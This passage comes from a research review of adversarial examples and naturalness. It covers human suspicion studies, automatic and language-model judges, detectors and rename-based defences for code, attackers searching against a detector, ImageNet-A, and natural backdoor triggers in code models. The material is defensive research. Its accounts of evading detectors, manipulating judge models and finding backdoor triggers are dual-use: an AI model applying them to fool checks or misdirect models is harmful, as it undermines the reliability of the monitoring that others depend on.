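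Readers suspect texts more often when more words have been changed, so the 60.33% depends partly on how heavily the sampled texts were altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their sample over different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, and more than a quarter of the judgements in the first part were of texts from the most heavily changed band. TextFooler normally changes about one word in six in short film reviews and a much smaller share in long ones, so readers would probably suspect its typical output less often than they did here. FGA's good result may be partly due to the same effect, because FGA never changes more than 20% of the words.

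Dyrmishi and colleagues' conclusion that grammar doesn't explain suspicion looks doubtful, because they may have swapped two figures. They report that readers suspected 44.6% of the texts with grammar errors and 73.0% of those without. But their questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If 44.6% is the figure for "yes" and 73.0% the figure for "no", readers were more suspicious of texts with bad grammar, as one would expect.

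### How much of a success rate survives

An attack that has to fool people as well as the model needs texts that keep their label and go unsuspected. Overall, 71.86% kept their label and 39.67% went unsuspected. With $v$ and $u$ for these two shares, the share $b$ that did both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; v + u - 1) \;\leq\; b \;\leq\; \min(v,\, u).$$

At least 11.53% of the texts passed both tests, since 28.14% failed on the label and 60.33% failed on naturalness, and the share is this low only if no text failed both. At most 39.67% passed both, which would require every text that passed on naturalness to have also kept its label.

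If an attack fools the model on 80 of 100 reviews, between 9 and 32 of those 80 would also go unnoticed by readers like the ones in this study.

The two shares alone don't determine how many texts both escape suspicion and keep their labels. Multiplying them gives 28.5%, which is right only if suspected and unsuspected texts kept their labels equally often. The true share may be higher, because garbled texts are both suspicious and hard to label, so the two failures may overlap. But if many texts are fluent and fail only on the label, as when "bad" replaces "good", the share is below 28.5%. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same readers both questions about the same texts and released the answers, so anyone could count the exact share.

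Readers also suspected 21.43% of the original texts. Adversarial texts escaped suspicion about half as often as originals (39.67% against 78.57%).

This calculation probably overstates how much a naturalness constraint would reduce attack success. It excludes unnatural examples after the attack has finished, and most of these attacks stop at the first text that fools the model. An attacker who knew which texts readers would reject could keep searching, and would sometimes find one that readers accept and that still fools the model.

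### When people write the attacks

People might choose better replacement words than automatic attacks do. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, gave 43 crowdworkers IMDB reviews and asked them to fool a classifier that was 93.8% accurate. Participants could replace words but not add or delete them. The screen coloured each word by its importance to the classifier and showed the new prediction after every change.

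When participants could use any words they liked, they succeeded on 86% of reviews. When they also had to preserve the meaning and grammar, they succeeded on 48.8%. The participants, interface and victim model were the same in both tasks, so the drop of about 37 points is close to a direct measurement of how much these constraints reduce attack success. It isn't exact, because the reviews differed and participants always did the unconstrained task first, as practice for the other.

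Mozes and colleagues then asked new participants to rate the sentiment and naturalness of the results from 1 to 5, and ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews for comparison. In the table, the fall in naturalness and the number of queries are for only the successful examples that kept their sentiment.

| Attacker | Success | Successes that kept their sentiment | Fall in naturalness rating | Average queries |
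|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 10.9 |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People kept the sentiment less often than any of the programs, despite instructions to keep it. About 28% of their attempts both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. By that count, their success rate fell about 58 points, rather than 37, from the 86% they managed without rules. Academic researchers with experience in language processing had a lower success rate than the crowdworkers.

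People needed few tries to succeed, but the figure of 10.9 excludes the queries used to colour the words, about one per word of the review. Participants also had far fewer tries than the programs, and might have recovered some of the lost success with thousands more.

Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness ratings between the successful human-written examples and those of any program, but the comparison included at most 48 human-written examples. Because the ratings vary so much, the fall of 0.50 could plausibly be anything from about 0.15 to 0.85. GeneticAttack's examples scored slightly higher than the originals.

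Ratings of long reviews may also miss a single odd word. BAE changed "dullest" to "liest", which isn't a word, and the review still scored 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the unaltered version.

TextFooler did well in Mozes and colleagues' study but badly in Dyrmishi and colleagues', where readers found 61.5% of its texts suspicious. Mozes and colleagues used longer reviews, in which TextFooler changed only 8.4% of the words, and they didn't ask readers whether a computer had been involved.

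### What a pixel bound guarantees

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested the assumption that a norm bound makes human checks of images unnecessary. They asked 399 people to pick one of ten labels for small pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw pictures designed to mislead people as well as the model. The second and third groups' pictures were about equally far from the originals.

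| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$: under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$: a distance of 6 (objects) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$: a tenth of the brightness range (objects) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are people's average accuracy. A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing slightly fewer pixels than the automatic attack. A few well-placed pixels can turn one digit into another, so a small norm doesn't guarantee validity, let alone naturalness.

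Sharif and colleagues point out that this doesn't invalidate earlier adversarial examples. Attacks don't normally try to mislead people, and in two of the three experiments people labelled the ordinary adversarial pictures about as well as the unaltered ones. The $L_\infty$ limit was also about three times the common bound of 8/255.

People usually notice a change long before they would relabel a picture. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured noticing directly. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph step by step, and stopped when it looked just different from the original. If a change moves $s$ pixel values by $a$ steps each, then its $p$-norm is

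$$\|x' - x\|_p = a\, s^{1/p}.$$

In a photograph of a cat, the typical participant noticed a change to 288 scattered values at 62 steps, but noticed a change to 288 values around the eyes at 37 steps. Under any norm of this family, two changes with the same $s$ should become noticeable at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. No such norm can fit both results, because none of them takes account of where people look.

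### Viewers hunting for altered photographs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested the attack M-Attack-V2 on both human viewers and current models. The attack alters a photograph so that a model asked to describe it describes a different picture, chosen by the attacker. The attacker computes the change on public models and hopes that it also works on the target model.

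Viewers saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered photographs in random order and labelled each one. With a bound of 16/255, they identified 42% of the altered photographs and wrongly flagged 2% of the unaltered ones. With a bound of 8/255, these rates were 27.4% and 6.9%, so the gap between them fell from 40 points to about 20.

Halving the bound also cost the attacker some success, but how much depended on the victim model.

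| Victim model | Success at 16/255 | Success at 8/255 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 69% | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 44% | 24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64% | 51% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 58% | 49% | 9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 98% | 2 |

This is good evidence of a trade-off, because only the bound changed and people confirmed that the pictures became harder to spot. The size of the drops is less certain. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests at the larger bound, the attack succeeded on 60% of pictures against GPT-6 Astra and 76% against GPT-6 Luna.

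*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a very different detection rate at 8/255, where the 330 people it surveyed identified over 80% of the altered pictures. They had first seen an unaltered picture next to a strongly altered one, so they knew what the pattern looked like. Each viewer also saw ten bird photographs in five versions, from unaltered to 8/255, and could compare the versions from memory. The two studies also used different attacks, and one pattern may be easier to see than the other. Even in this survey, viewers did poorly with the smallest changes.

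*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a way to compare different kinds of image attack, such as recolouring a picture and adding noise, at equal visibility. The study ran each attack at three bounds, measured how often people spotted the results, and plotted attack success against that rate.

### How the design of a study moves the result

Showing the original next to the altered version makes changes easier to find and probably lowers naturalness ratings, since a reader may dislike a good word merely because the original was better. The ratings for ALERT and Strike came from such comparisons. But seeing both versions can raise ratings of how well the meaning was preserved, as Morris and colleagues warned, because shared wording makes two passages seem similar. If the people an attacker has to fool never see the original, showing raters each input alone is a better test.

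ALERT's study highlighted the changes, so it measured how good a replacement is when someone looks straight at it, not whether anyone would notice it. Readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study missed nearly half of the altered words even when they knew how many there were, so a highlighted word gets much more scrutiny than it would in ordinary reading.

Nearly all these participants also knew to look for alterations, and people who don't expect any would presumably notice fewer.

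Forced choices can make percentages hard to interpret. In a second study by Zhao and colleagues, ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 32% of M-Attack-V2's pictures and 84% of those from an attack called AnyAttack. Because participants had to pick half the pictures, the four rates had to average 50%, however visible the changes were. Replacing AnyAttack with a subtler attack would have raised M-Attack-V2's figure even if its pictures stayed the same. Readers can therefore use the study to rank the attacks, but not to estimate how often people would detect any of them.

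Expertise does not consistently help people notice adversarial text. Among Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers, people with professional English suspected 64.6% of adversarial texts, native speakers 57.0% and people with limited English 54.8%. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports that readers with experience of academic writing did not find it easy to spot synonym swaps in research papers, even when they knew the text had been altered. A paper is far longer than a 50-word review, which may have made the swaps hard to find despite the readers' experience. Studies of code need programmers as raters, because other people don't know what a normal variable name looks like.

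Inattentive raters miss changes that others would see, which makes an attack look better than it is. Sen and colleagues included trials with an obvious sudden change and kept only the 42 of 68 participants who caught it every time. Fazlija and colleagues also gave every participant a colour-vision test, since many unrestricted attacks work by recolouring. In their first experiment, 17 of the 128 people they invited failed the test, although the recruiting site had already screened out anyone who reported being colour-blind.

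Using few raters makes the average rating less certain without biasing it. Even a clear difference between altered and original inputs may then not reach statistical significance, and researchers can easily misread that as evidence that the two look alike. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than their tolerance of 0.2, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Small samples make passing harder because they leave more uncertainty about the size of the difference.

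In one study, 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, shown one at a time. All six attacks failed. Three of them changed colours, including Natural Color Fool, and three used diffusion models. The target model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes, so the attacks may have needed more visible changes than they would against an ordinary classifier.

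## Automatic measures of naturalness and defences built on them

People rate naturalness too slowly for an attack that has to screen thousands of candidates, so attackers and researchers mostly rely on automatic measures. The common measures agree poorly with human ratings. Language models used as judges agree better, but one scored ALERT's programs less than half as high as programmers had in ALERT's own user study. Defenders also use automatic measures, because someone may have altered an input that looks unnatural.

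### What each measure misses

Edit counts measure how much of an input an attack changed, such as the share of words replaced or the number of single-character edits, but not what the new words are. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a film review in which an attack changed "any better" to "any best". Only 4.8% of the words were different, the grammar checker found no new error, and the embedding similarity to the original was 85.2%. All three values were within the attack's limits, although most readers would notice the mistake.

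Embedding similarity is still widely used. Duan and colleagues, for example, used it in Strike to rank code changes written by a language model. Like edit counts, it measures likeness to the original, and it can stay high even when a new word reverses the meaning. Chiang and Lee explain that this happens because most sentence encoders never learned to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

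A language model can compute the perplexity of any text or program without comparing it to the original. But the score covers the whole passage, so a few strange names hardly affect it in a long program. Routine code can also remain predictable after an attack, and unusual code has high perplexity even when unaltered.

A judge model is a language model asked to score how natural an input is. It can take the meaning of a name or sentence into account, but its scores depend on its instructions. *SilentStriker* (2025) instructs its judge to be "as generous as possible" and allows 60 to 80 points out of 100 for a sentence that may be meaningless. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier research that judge models for code approximate human preferences on average, but that their judgments vary with the model, the task format and the prompt.

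Language-model judges also make plain mistakes. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether 2,686 Java and Python functions were correct. GPT-4-turbo did best but still often misjudged them. Researchers can check a naturalness score only against people's opinions, since there is no equivalent of running the code to see whether it is correct.

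### GPT-4's scores for 50,000 adversarial programs

Mu and colleagues made the largest such comparison for code. They ran ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and WIR-Random on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, using the same three tasks as Du and colleagues, and kept the successful examples, which numbered more than 50,000. They gave GPT-4 each altered program together with the original and told it to assess how well each new name fitted its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. GPT-4 then produced a short analysis and a score from 1 to 5.

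In one program, an attack changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and the method name `copy` to `create`. GPT-4 gave the result a 2, partly because "Blace" means nothing.

The success rates in the table are averages over the nine combinations of model and task, calculated from Mu and colleagues' figures. The last two columns compare GPT-4 with six human annotators, all computing professionals with at least three years of programming experience.

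| Attack | Names | Success | GPT-4's average score | Same score as people | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | random | 57.07% | 1.16 | 86% | 100% |
| WIR-Random | random | 38.95% | 1.18 | 82% | 100% |
| BeamAttack | natural | 23.72% | 2.33 | 57% | 97% |
| ALERT | natural | 20.73% | 1.94 | 49% | 90% |

MHM, which uses random names, had a success rate 36 points higher than ALERT, which uses natural ones. The gap was 37.51 points in Du and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments used the same models and datasets, so the result confirms the earlier measurement but doesn't extend it to new kinds of code. Naturalness isn't the only influence on success. GPT-4 rated MHM and WIR-Random equally unnatural, yet their success rates differed by 18 points, and BeamAttack beat ALERT on both success and naturalness.

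Much of GPT-4's close agreement with people on MHM could be due to chance. GPT-4 gave most of MHM's programs a 1, and two judges who assigned scores at random in the same proportions would agree on roughly three quarters of them. For ALERT, the same rough calculation gives a chance rate of about a third, so the 49% agreement is better than chance, but not by much.

Mu and colleagues also compare GPT-4's scores with the annotators' scores using a Mann-Whitney test. They treat p-values below 0.05 as a sign that the two were consistent, but a small p-value in that test is normally evidence that the two sets of scores differ.

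### Which measures follow human ratings

Mu and colleagues next fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on half of GPT-4's scores and analyses. They call it EP-Metric when it acts as a judge. They compared EP-Metric and seven older measures with the human scores on the other half. Each figure below is the average of three correlation coefficients, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A good measure of change or surprise should correlate negatively with naturalness.

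| Measure | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Share of identifiers changed | −0.21 |
| Share of tokens changed | −0.30 |
| Edit distance | −0.44 |
| Embedding similarity of the whole program | 0.44 |
| CodeBERTScore (embedding similarity, token by token) | 0.44 |
| CodeBLEU (overlap in wording and structure) | 0.04 |
| Perplexity | −0.03 |
| EP-Metric | 0.68 |

Perplexity was useless here, which seems to conflict with evidence that readers prefer predictable code. Mu and colleagues cite similar evidence, but it concerns developers choosing between versions of the same code. A whole program's perplexity probably depends more on how routine the original was than on what the attack changed. The increase in perplexity from the original to the altered version might be a better measure.

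Embedding similarity and edit distance did much better, though this may be partly because random names are easy to separate from natural ones. The correlations appear to cover all four attacks together, so a measure could score well by making that distinction and still be poor at telling ALERT's good names from its bad ones. An attacker who already uses natural names would need the second distinction.

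EP-Metric had an advantage over the other measures because it was trained on examples from the same attacks and datasets. Its scores for ALERT exactly matched the annotators' 55% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4's.

### Why ALERT scored 1.94 in one study and 3.95 in another

In Yang and colleagues' user study, four programmers rated the naturalness of ALERT's examples at an average of 3.95 out of 5. In the study for *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, which introduced CODA, four other programmers gave ALERT's examples an average of about 4.50. GPT-4's average rating was 1.94.

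Harsh scoring by GPT-4 can't explain all of this. GPT-4 gave ALERT's programs the same score as Mu and colleagues' annotators 49% of the time, and a score one point away another 41%. Even if the annotators scored every remaining program four points higher than GPT-4 did, their average would be about 2.75, assuming the test half was typical. Programmers in one study therefore disagreed with those in the others.

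However, the annotators may not have been fully independent of GPT-4. Mu and colleagues told them to disregard "the length of the answers", which suggests they may have read the models' written analyses. If so, those analyses could have lowered the scores the annotators gave.

Yang and colleagues asked raters how far they agreed that the new name looked natural and preserved the original meaning. GPT-4 was asked to judge much the same things, but its instructions also described the program as an adversarial example, which may have made it more critical. GPT-4 gave one score for the whole program, so a single bad name could lower the score even if several others were good. Neither paper tested whether these differences matter.

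All the raters saw the original beside the altered version, so this can't explain the gap. Yang and colleagues and the CODA study also highlighted the changes, which, if anything, should have lowered the scores.

Length is also a weak explanation. Yang and colleagues used only snippets of up to 200 tokens, while Mu and colleagues removed only the few examples over their model's 4,096-token limit. But the CODA study mentions no length cap, and ALERT scored even higher there.

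The choice of examples is a better supported explanation. Yang and colleagues required, among other conditions, that all three attacks had broken a program. Only 196 programs qualified, and they sampled 100 of those. The CODA study also compared three attacks on the same inputs, so its examples were probably skewed towards programs that were easy to break. By contrast, Mu and colleagues included nearly every successful attack.

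Their own figures suggest that attacks produce better names when the target is easier to fool. In summarisation, where ALERT succeeded on 31% to 59% of inputs, its average scores were 2.04 to 2.17. In the other two tasks, where it succeeded on 2% to 15%, they were 1.40 to 1.79. This difference is far smaller than the two-point gap in dispute, but Yang and colleagues may have attacked even easier targets. Their raters judged attacks on vulnerability detectors that were about 64% accurate, whereas Mu and colleagues' three detectors were at least 98.9% accurate.

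The selection of easy programs probably explains part of the conflict, but the papers don't have enough evidence to explain the rest. Giving Yang and colleagues' 100 snippets to GPT-4 with Mu and colleagues' prompt would show how much of the conflict is due to the judge and how much to the programs. In all these studies, ALERT's names look more natural than random ones.

### EP-Shield: finding odd names and replacing them

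Renaming a variable doesn't change a program's behaviour, so defenders as well as attackers can rename variables. A defender can replace suspicious names with ordinary ones before passing the program to the victim model, without needing to know the original names.

Mu and colleagues built a defence called EP-Shield on this idea. They asked GPT-4 to find the names in each adversarial program that an attacker had probably replaced and to suggest more reasonable ones. They kept about 46,000 repaired programs for which the victim model's answer was right again, and used half of them to train the same small model as before. In use, EP-Shield is meant to work in two steps:

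1. It scores the incoming program for naturalness and flags it if the score is 2 or lower.
2. It renames the suspicious identifiers in a flagged program and passes the result to the victim model.

The Java method `float4` combined four bytes into a floating-point number. An attack renamed the method `f256` and its parameter `d` to `j`, and the victim model summarised it as calculating "the F256 value of two bits". EP-Shield renamed the method `calculateFloat` and its parameters `byte1` to `byte4`. The new summary, "Calculate a float from four bytes", was closer to the human-written summary than the victim model's summary of the original code was.

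The table shows how often the defence restored the right answer on adversarial programs, as a range across the three victim models. The last column covers victim models retrained on adversarial examples.

| Task | EP-Shield | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 98.2% to 98.8% | 20.8% to 89.8% |
| Vulnerability detection | 87.2% to 95.9% | 87.5% to 92.2% |
| Summarisation | 89.0% to 91.1% | 65.9% to 80.2% |

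In vulnerability detection, EP-Shield also handled 87% to 99.5% of cases from RNNS, an attack it hadn't trained on. It did worse on authorship attribution, a task it hadn't trained on either, where it restored 69% to 77% of the answers. This is probably because programmers have their own habits in naming variables, which a conventional new name doesn't restore.

These rates appear to cover only the second step, in which the model receives a program that an attacker has certainly altered. The first step is harder to assess. Mu and colleagues describe over 80% of adversarial examples as detectable, but they base this on scores from GPT-4, which could compare each example with the original. A real defender would have only the program it receives. Even with the original, GPT-4 gave 43% to 47% of BeamAttack's summarisation examples a score of 3 or higher, so a threshold of 2 would let them through.

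Mu and colleagues also ran the EP-Metric detector on 1,000 clean programs per task and counted how many it wrongly flagged at each possible threshold.

| Flag programs that score at most | Clone detection | Summarisation | Vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44% | 2.23% | 0.58% |
| 2 (chosen) | 6.07% | 9.47% | 3.91% |
| 3 | 15.44% | 16.76% | 7.29% |
| 4 | 64.30% | 60.52% | 62.27% |

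If attackers have altered 10 of 1,000 programs, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 6.07% flags about 60 clean programs and at most ten altered ones. Reviewing them all by hand would be a nuisance. The false alarms matter less if the system only renames a few variables in each flagged program, though Mu and colleagues don't report how often renaming variables in clean code makes a correct answer wrong.

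The false alarms imply that clean programs scored 4.1 to 4.3 on average, a baseline that ALERT's user study lacked. Natural code therefore averages below 5 even with this judge, and a score of 3.95 would be close to normal.

### A detector for altered text

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) built a similar defence for text in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*. They trained a BERT classifier in two stages, first on texts with random alterations of the kind that attacks make, and then on real adversarial examples. The classifier outputs an anomaly score, the estimated probability that an attack has altered the text.

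The detector caught 73% to 91% of the examples from TextFooler and BERT-Attack, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged 3% to 19% of unaltered texts. In their other paper, Wang and colleagues trained one detector on four attacks and tested it on three new ones. It caught 71% to 92% of the new attacks' examples, so the alterations must share features.

The detector was trained to identify texts that an attack had altered, without human judgements of which texts seem odd. It may detect traces that a reader would miss. It also takes no account of validity. An attack changed a review that praised a film for capturing a man's spirit and work unusually well into "There's rarely a film of a man and his job". The detector gave the altered text an anomaly score of only 0.4%, although the praise was gone.

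When the detector flags a text, the defence makes three randomly altered copies, for example by swapping synonyms or changing the tense, and averages the victim model's predictions for them. On short film reviews, this raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 16.7% to 66.8%. False alarms do little harm here because Wang and colleagues also trained the victim model on altered copies, which slightly raised accuracy on clean reviews, from 86.4% to 87.0%.

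### When the attacker can consult the detector

An attacker with a copy of the detector can discard flagged candidates and keep searching. Wang and colleagues tested this by requiring each attack to keep the anomaly score below 0.5. The table shows success rates against BERT. The "filtered afterwards" columns, calculated from the detection rates, give the approximate success rate if the attacker ignored the detector and it then removed the examples it recognised. SST-2 is a second set of short film reviews.

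| Dataset | TextFooler, no detector | Filtered afterwards | Rule during search | BERT-Attack, no detector | Filtered afterwards | Rule during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 80.5% | 16% | 35.2% | 84.7% | 23% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 61.0% | 6% | 31.4% | 87.2% | 12% | 11.5% |
| IMDB | 86.6% | 14% | 40.4% | 87.5% | 11% | 18.9% |
| MNLI | 86.5% | 11% | 38.3% | 89.8% | 12% | 15.2% |

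Access to the detector more than doubled TextFooler's success on every dataset. BERT-Attack gained much less, and on short film reviews it did worse than when its output was filtered afterwards. Perhaps the rule also blocked intermediate texts that would have led to an undetected success.

Since only the rule changed, these results also show that this constraint lowers attack success by 30 to 48 points for TextFooler and by 69 to 76 points for BERT-Attack. Morris and colleagues found a larger drop for TextFooler, of more than 70 points, with limits based on human judgments. But Wang and colleagues' rule requires only that a text escape one particular detector, and it adds nothing to the attacks' own loose limits on changes in meaning.

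An attacker who searches against an automatic measure may also find errors that it misses. The adjusted TextFooler already does this with LanguageTool when it picks wrong verb forms that the checker doesn't flag. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) cites several studies in which small changes to an input manipulated a judge model's verdict, and *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) warns that altered code can mislead a judge into accepting flawed programs. A high score is weaker evidence of naturalness if the attacker searched against the measure that gave it.

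The repair step can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested back translation, which uses a neural network to translate a text into another language and back. When applied to finished TextFooler examples on SST-2, it raised BERT's accuracy from 36.2% to 76.6%. But when TextFooler attacked BERT with back translation already in place, accuracy was 36.0%, no better than without a defence. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the translation network itself being open to attack.

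Replacing random words with synonyms worked much better, with an accuracy of 74.5% during the attack, because the randomness also disrupted the feedback that guides the search. When the attacker averaged the victim's answers over five randomised copies, the accuracy of the full defence fell by only 2 to 7 points. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that use the victim's gradients.

EP-Shield's repair step is also a neural network that rewrites the input, and Mu and colleagues tested it only on adversarial examples that had already been generated. They suggest that attackers could use EP-Shield's naturalness score as a new constraint, but they didn't run such an attack. Cost might deter some attackers, since Mu and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 for each of ALERT's roughly 2,000 queries would cost about $18 per adversarial example. A model with 7 billion parameters, like EP-Shield's,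 is far cheaper to run, both for the defender and for an attacker who has a copy.

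## Errors on inputs that nobody altered

A photograph that nobody has altered is fully natural, so checking inputs for signs of an attack doesn't help when a model mislabels one. Such a photograph falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial example but belongs to the broader set $\mathcal{A}_u$ of realistic images that people and the model label differently. An attacker who can use any photograph therefore loses no success by keeping the input natural, as long as they can find one that the model gets wrong.

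### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 such photographs in a test set called ImageNet-A. They used 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, chosen so that any confusion between them would be a bad mistake. Mixing up two similar breeds of terrier says little about a classifier, but calling a Persian cat a candle is plainly wrong. They then worked in four steps:

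1. They downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had tagged with one of the categories.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted it if any crop got the right label, or if either classifier gave the right label more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, so that a few common ones wouldn't fill the set.
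4. They picked out by hand clear photographs that showed only one of the categories.

For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the classifiers got wrong left 8,925, and limiting repeats of the same confusion left 1,452. They chose 80 of these by hand and say they could have chosen hundreds more with more time.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of ImageNet-A images correctly. The classifiers often seemed to rely on the background or a single feature. They associated wood with nails, snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Collins and colleagues later designed NatADiff to generate pictures that exploit the same weakness. In a series of pictures of one swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between unrelated classes, including a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

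### Accuracy at release and now

The first four results in the table come from Hendrycks and colleagues and the rest from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced the PEcore models.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152, a larger version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million pictures | 11.41% |
| DeiT-base, an early vision transformer | 28.2% |
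| PEcore B, about 0.1 billion parameters | 62.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 90.5% |
| PEcore G, about 1.9 billion parameters | 92.6% |

Typical classifiers were right at least 90% of the time on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 categories. The newly trained ResNet-50 was not used to select the photographs, so its 2.17% accuracy shows that the errors were not limited to the two classifiers used in the selection.

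The best recent models have reached the estimated human level, but the estimate is too rough to show whether they have passed it. PEcore G still scored highest in a comparison published a year later in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026). That paper also lists small models that score as low as 14.9% under a different test procedure, so new models don't necessarily do well on these photographs.

PEcore G scores 85.4% on ImageNet and does better on ImageNet-A, probably because ImageNet-A's 200 clearly different categories are easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000, many of which overlap.

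The rise from 2% to over 90% fits Stutz, Hein and Schiele's view that realistic adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, which become rarer as models improve. Newer models will still fail on some natural photographs, but ImageNet-A doesn't measure this well because its photographs were chosen for fooling ResNet-50.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, repeated the filtering with a stronger model, a version of CLIP that had scored 71.28% on ImageNet-A. They searched existing test sets and kept the pictures that CLIP misclassified at all 324 zoom settings. The leading standard-resolution classifiers of the time scored below 19% on the resulting dataset.

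Taesiri and colleagues also found that some of ImageNet-A's difficulty came from how the photographs were framed. When they enlarged each photograph and kept only the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. Many of the objects were evidently too small in the frame for the model to recognise.

Training a model to resist crafted changes doesn't seem to help it with difficult photographs that nobody altered. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, and its accuracy on such photographs was 1.68%, slightly below an ordinary ResNet-50's. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found the same with CLIP in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. Versions trained to resist small pixel changes scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, less than standard CLIP, although the two did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

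### How often ordinary photographs fool a model

Hendrycks and colleagues removed the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly from ImageNet-A, so error rates on the dataset don't measure how often models fail on unfiltered photographs. A classifier could get 98% of the remaining photographs wrong whether it failed on one in three of the original photographs or one in a thousand.

The classifiers failed on 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, or 11%, which is a rough guide to how often they err. The figure may be too high, because nobody checked that all 8,925 showed a recognisable dragonfly. But the filter discarded every photograph that was classified correctly in even one crop, so it missed many ordinary mistakes.

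Photographs that nobody has filtered by the model's answers give a better estimate. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabeled 31,250 ImageNet pictures from 625 categories. On 16,177 of them, the annotators found exactly one correct label and it matched the original. The classifier EVA-02 was right on 96.37% of these pictures, failing on about one in 28, and GPT-4o was right on 86.12%.

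These error rates are probably a little low for photographs in general. Kisel and colleagues left out most of the wild-animal categories that only an expert can tell apart, and pictures with a single undisputed label are probably easier to classify than the rest.

A model's correct answer can also be counted as an error if the image's label is wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that about 12% of the original labels in ImageNet's validation set are incorrect and that a third of the pictures show objects from more than one category. One snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a similar-looking species. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

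Filtering for a model's errors raises the share of mislabeled photographs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs have the wrong label and that a model gets 5% of the other 950 wrong. A filter that keeps every disagreement between model and label will keep about 48 real errors and up to 50 photographs on which the model was right. Hendrycks and colleagues selected images for ImageNet-A by hand, which should have removed most such cases. But Volkov and colleagues report that ImageNet's annotation problems carry over to the test sets derived from it, including ImageNet-A, so PEcore G may be right on some of the images it is still counted as getting wrong.

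### Natural backdoors in code models

A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a model give a particular output whenever the input contains a certain trigger, such as a variable name. Attackers normally plant one by tampering with the training data. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found backdoors in code models that nobody had tampered with, and calls them natural backdoors.

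StarCoder, a public language model for code, correctly summarised a program as closing an item, but described it as opening a project after Chen and colleagues renamed `id` to `jupyter_eid`. They changed the program but not the model, so the case is evidence about unaltered inputs only if programmers might choose such a name themselves.

Chen and colleagues did not come across the names in real code. They used EliBadCode, a tool for finding and removing planted backdoors, which needs access to the model's insides. For a wanted output $y$, it looks for the name $t$ that minimises

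$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(f(x \oplus t),\, y)\big],$$

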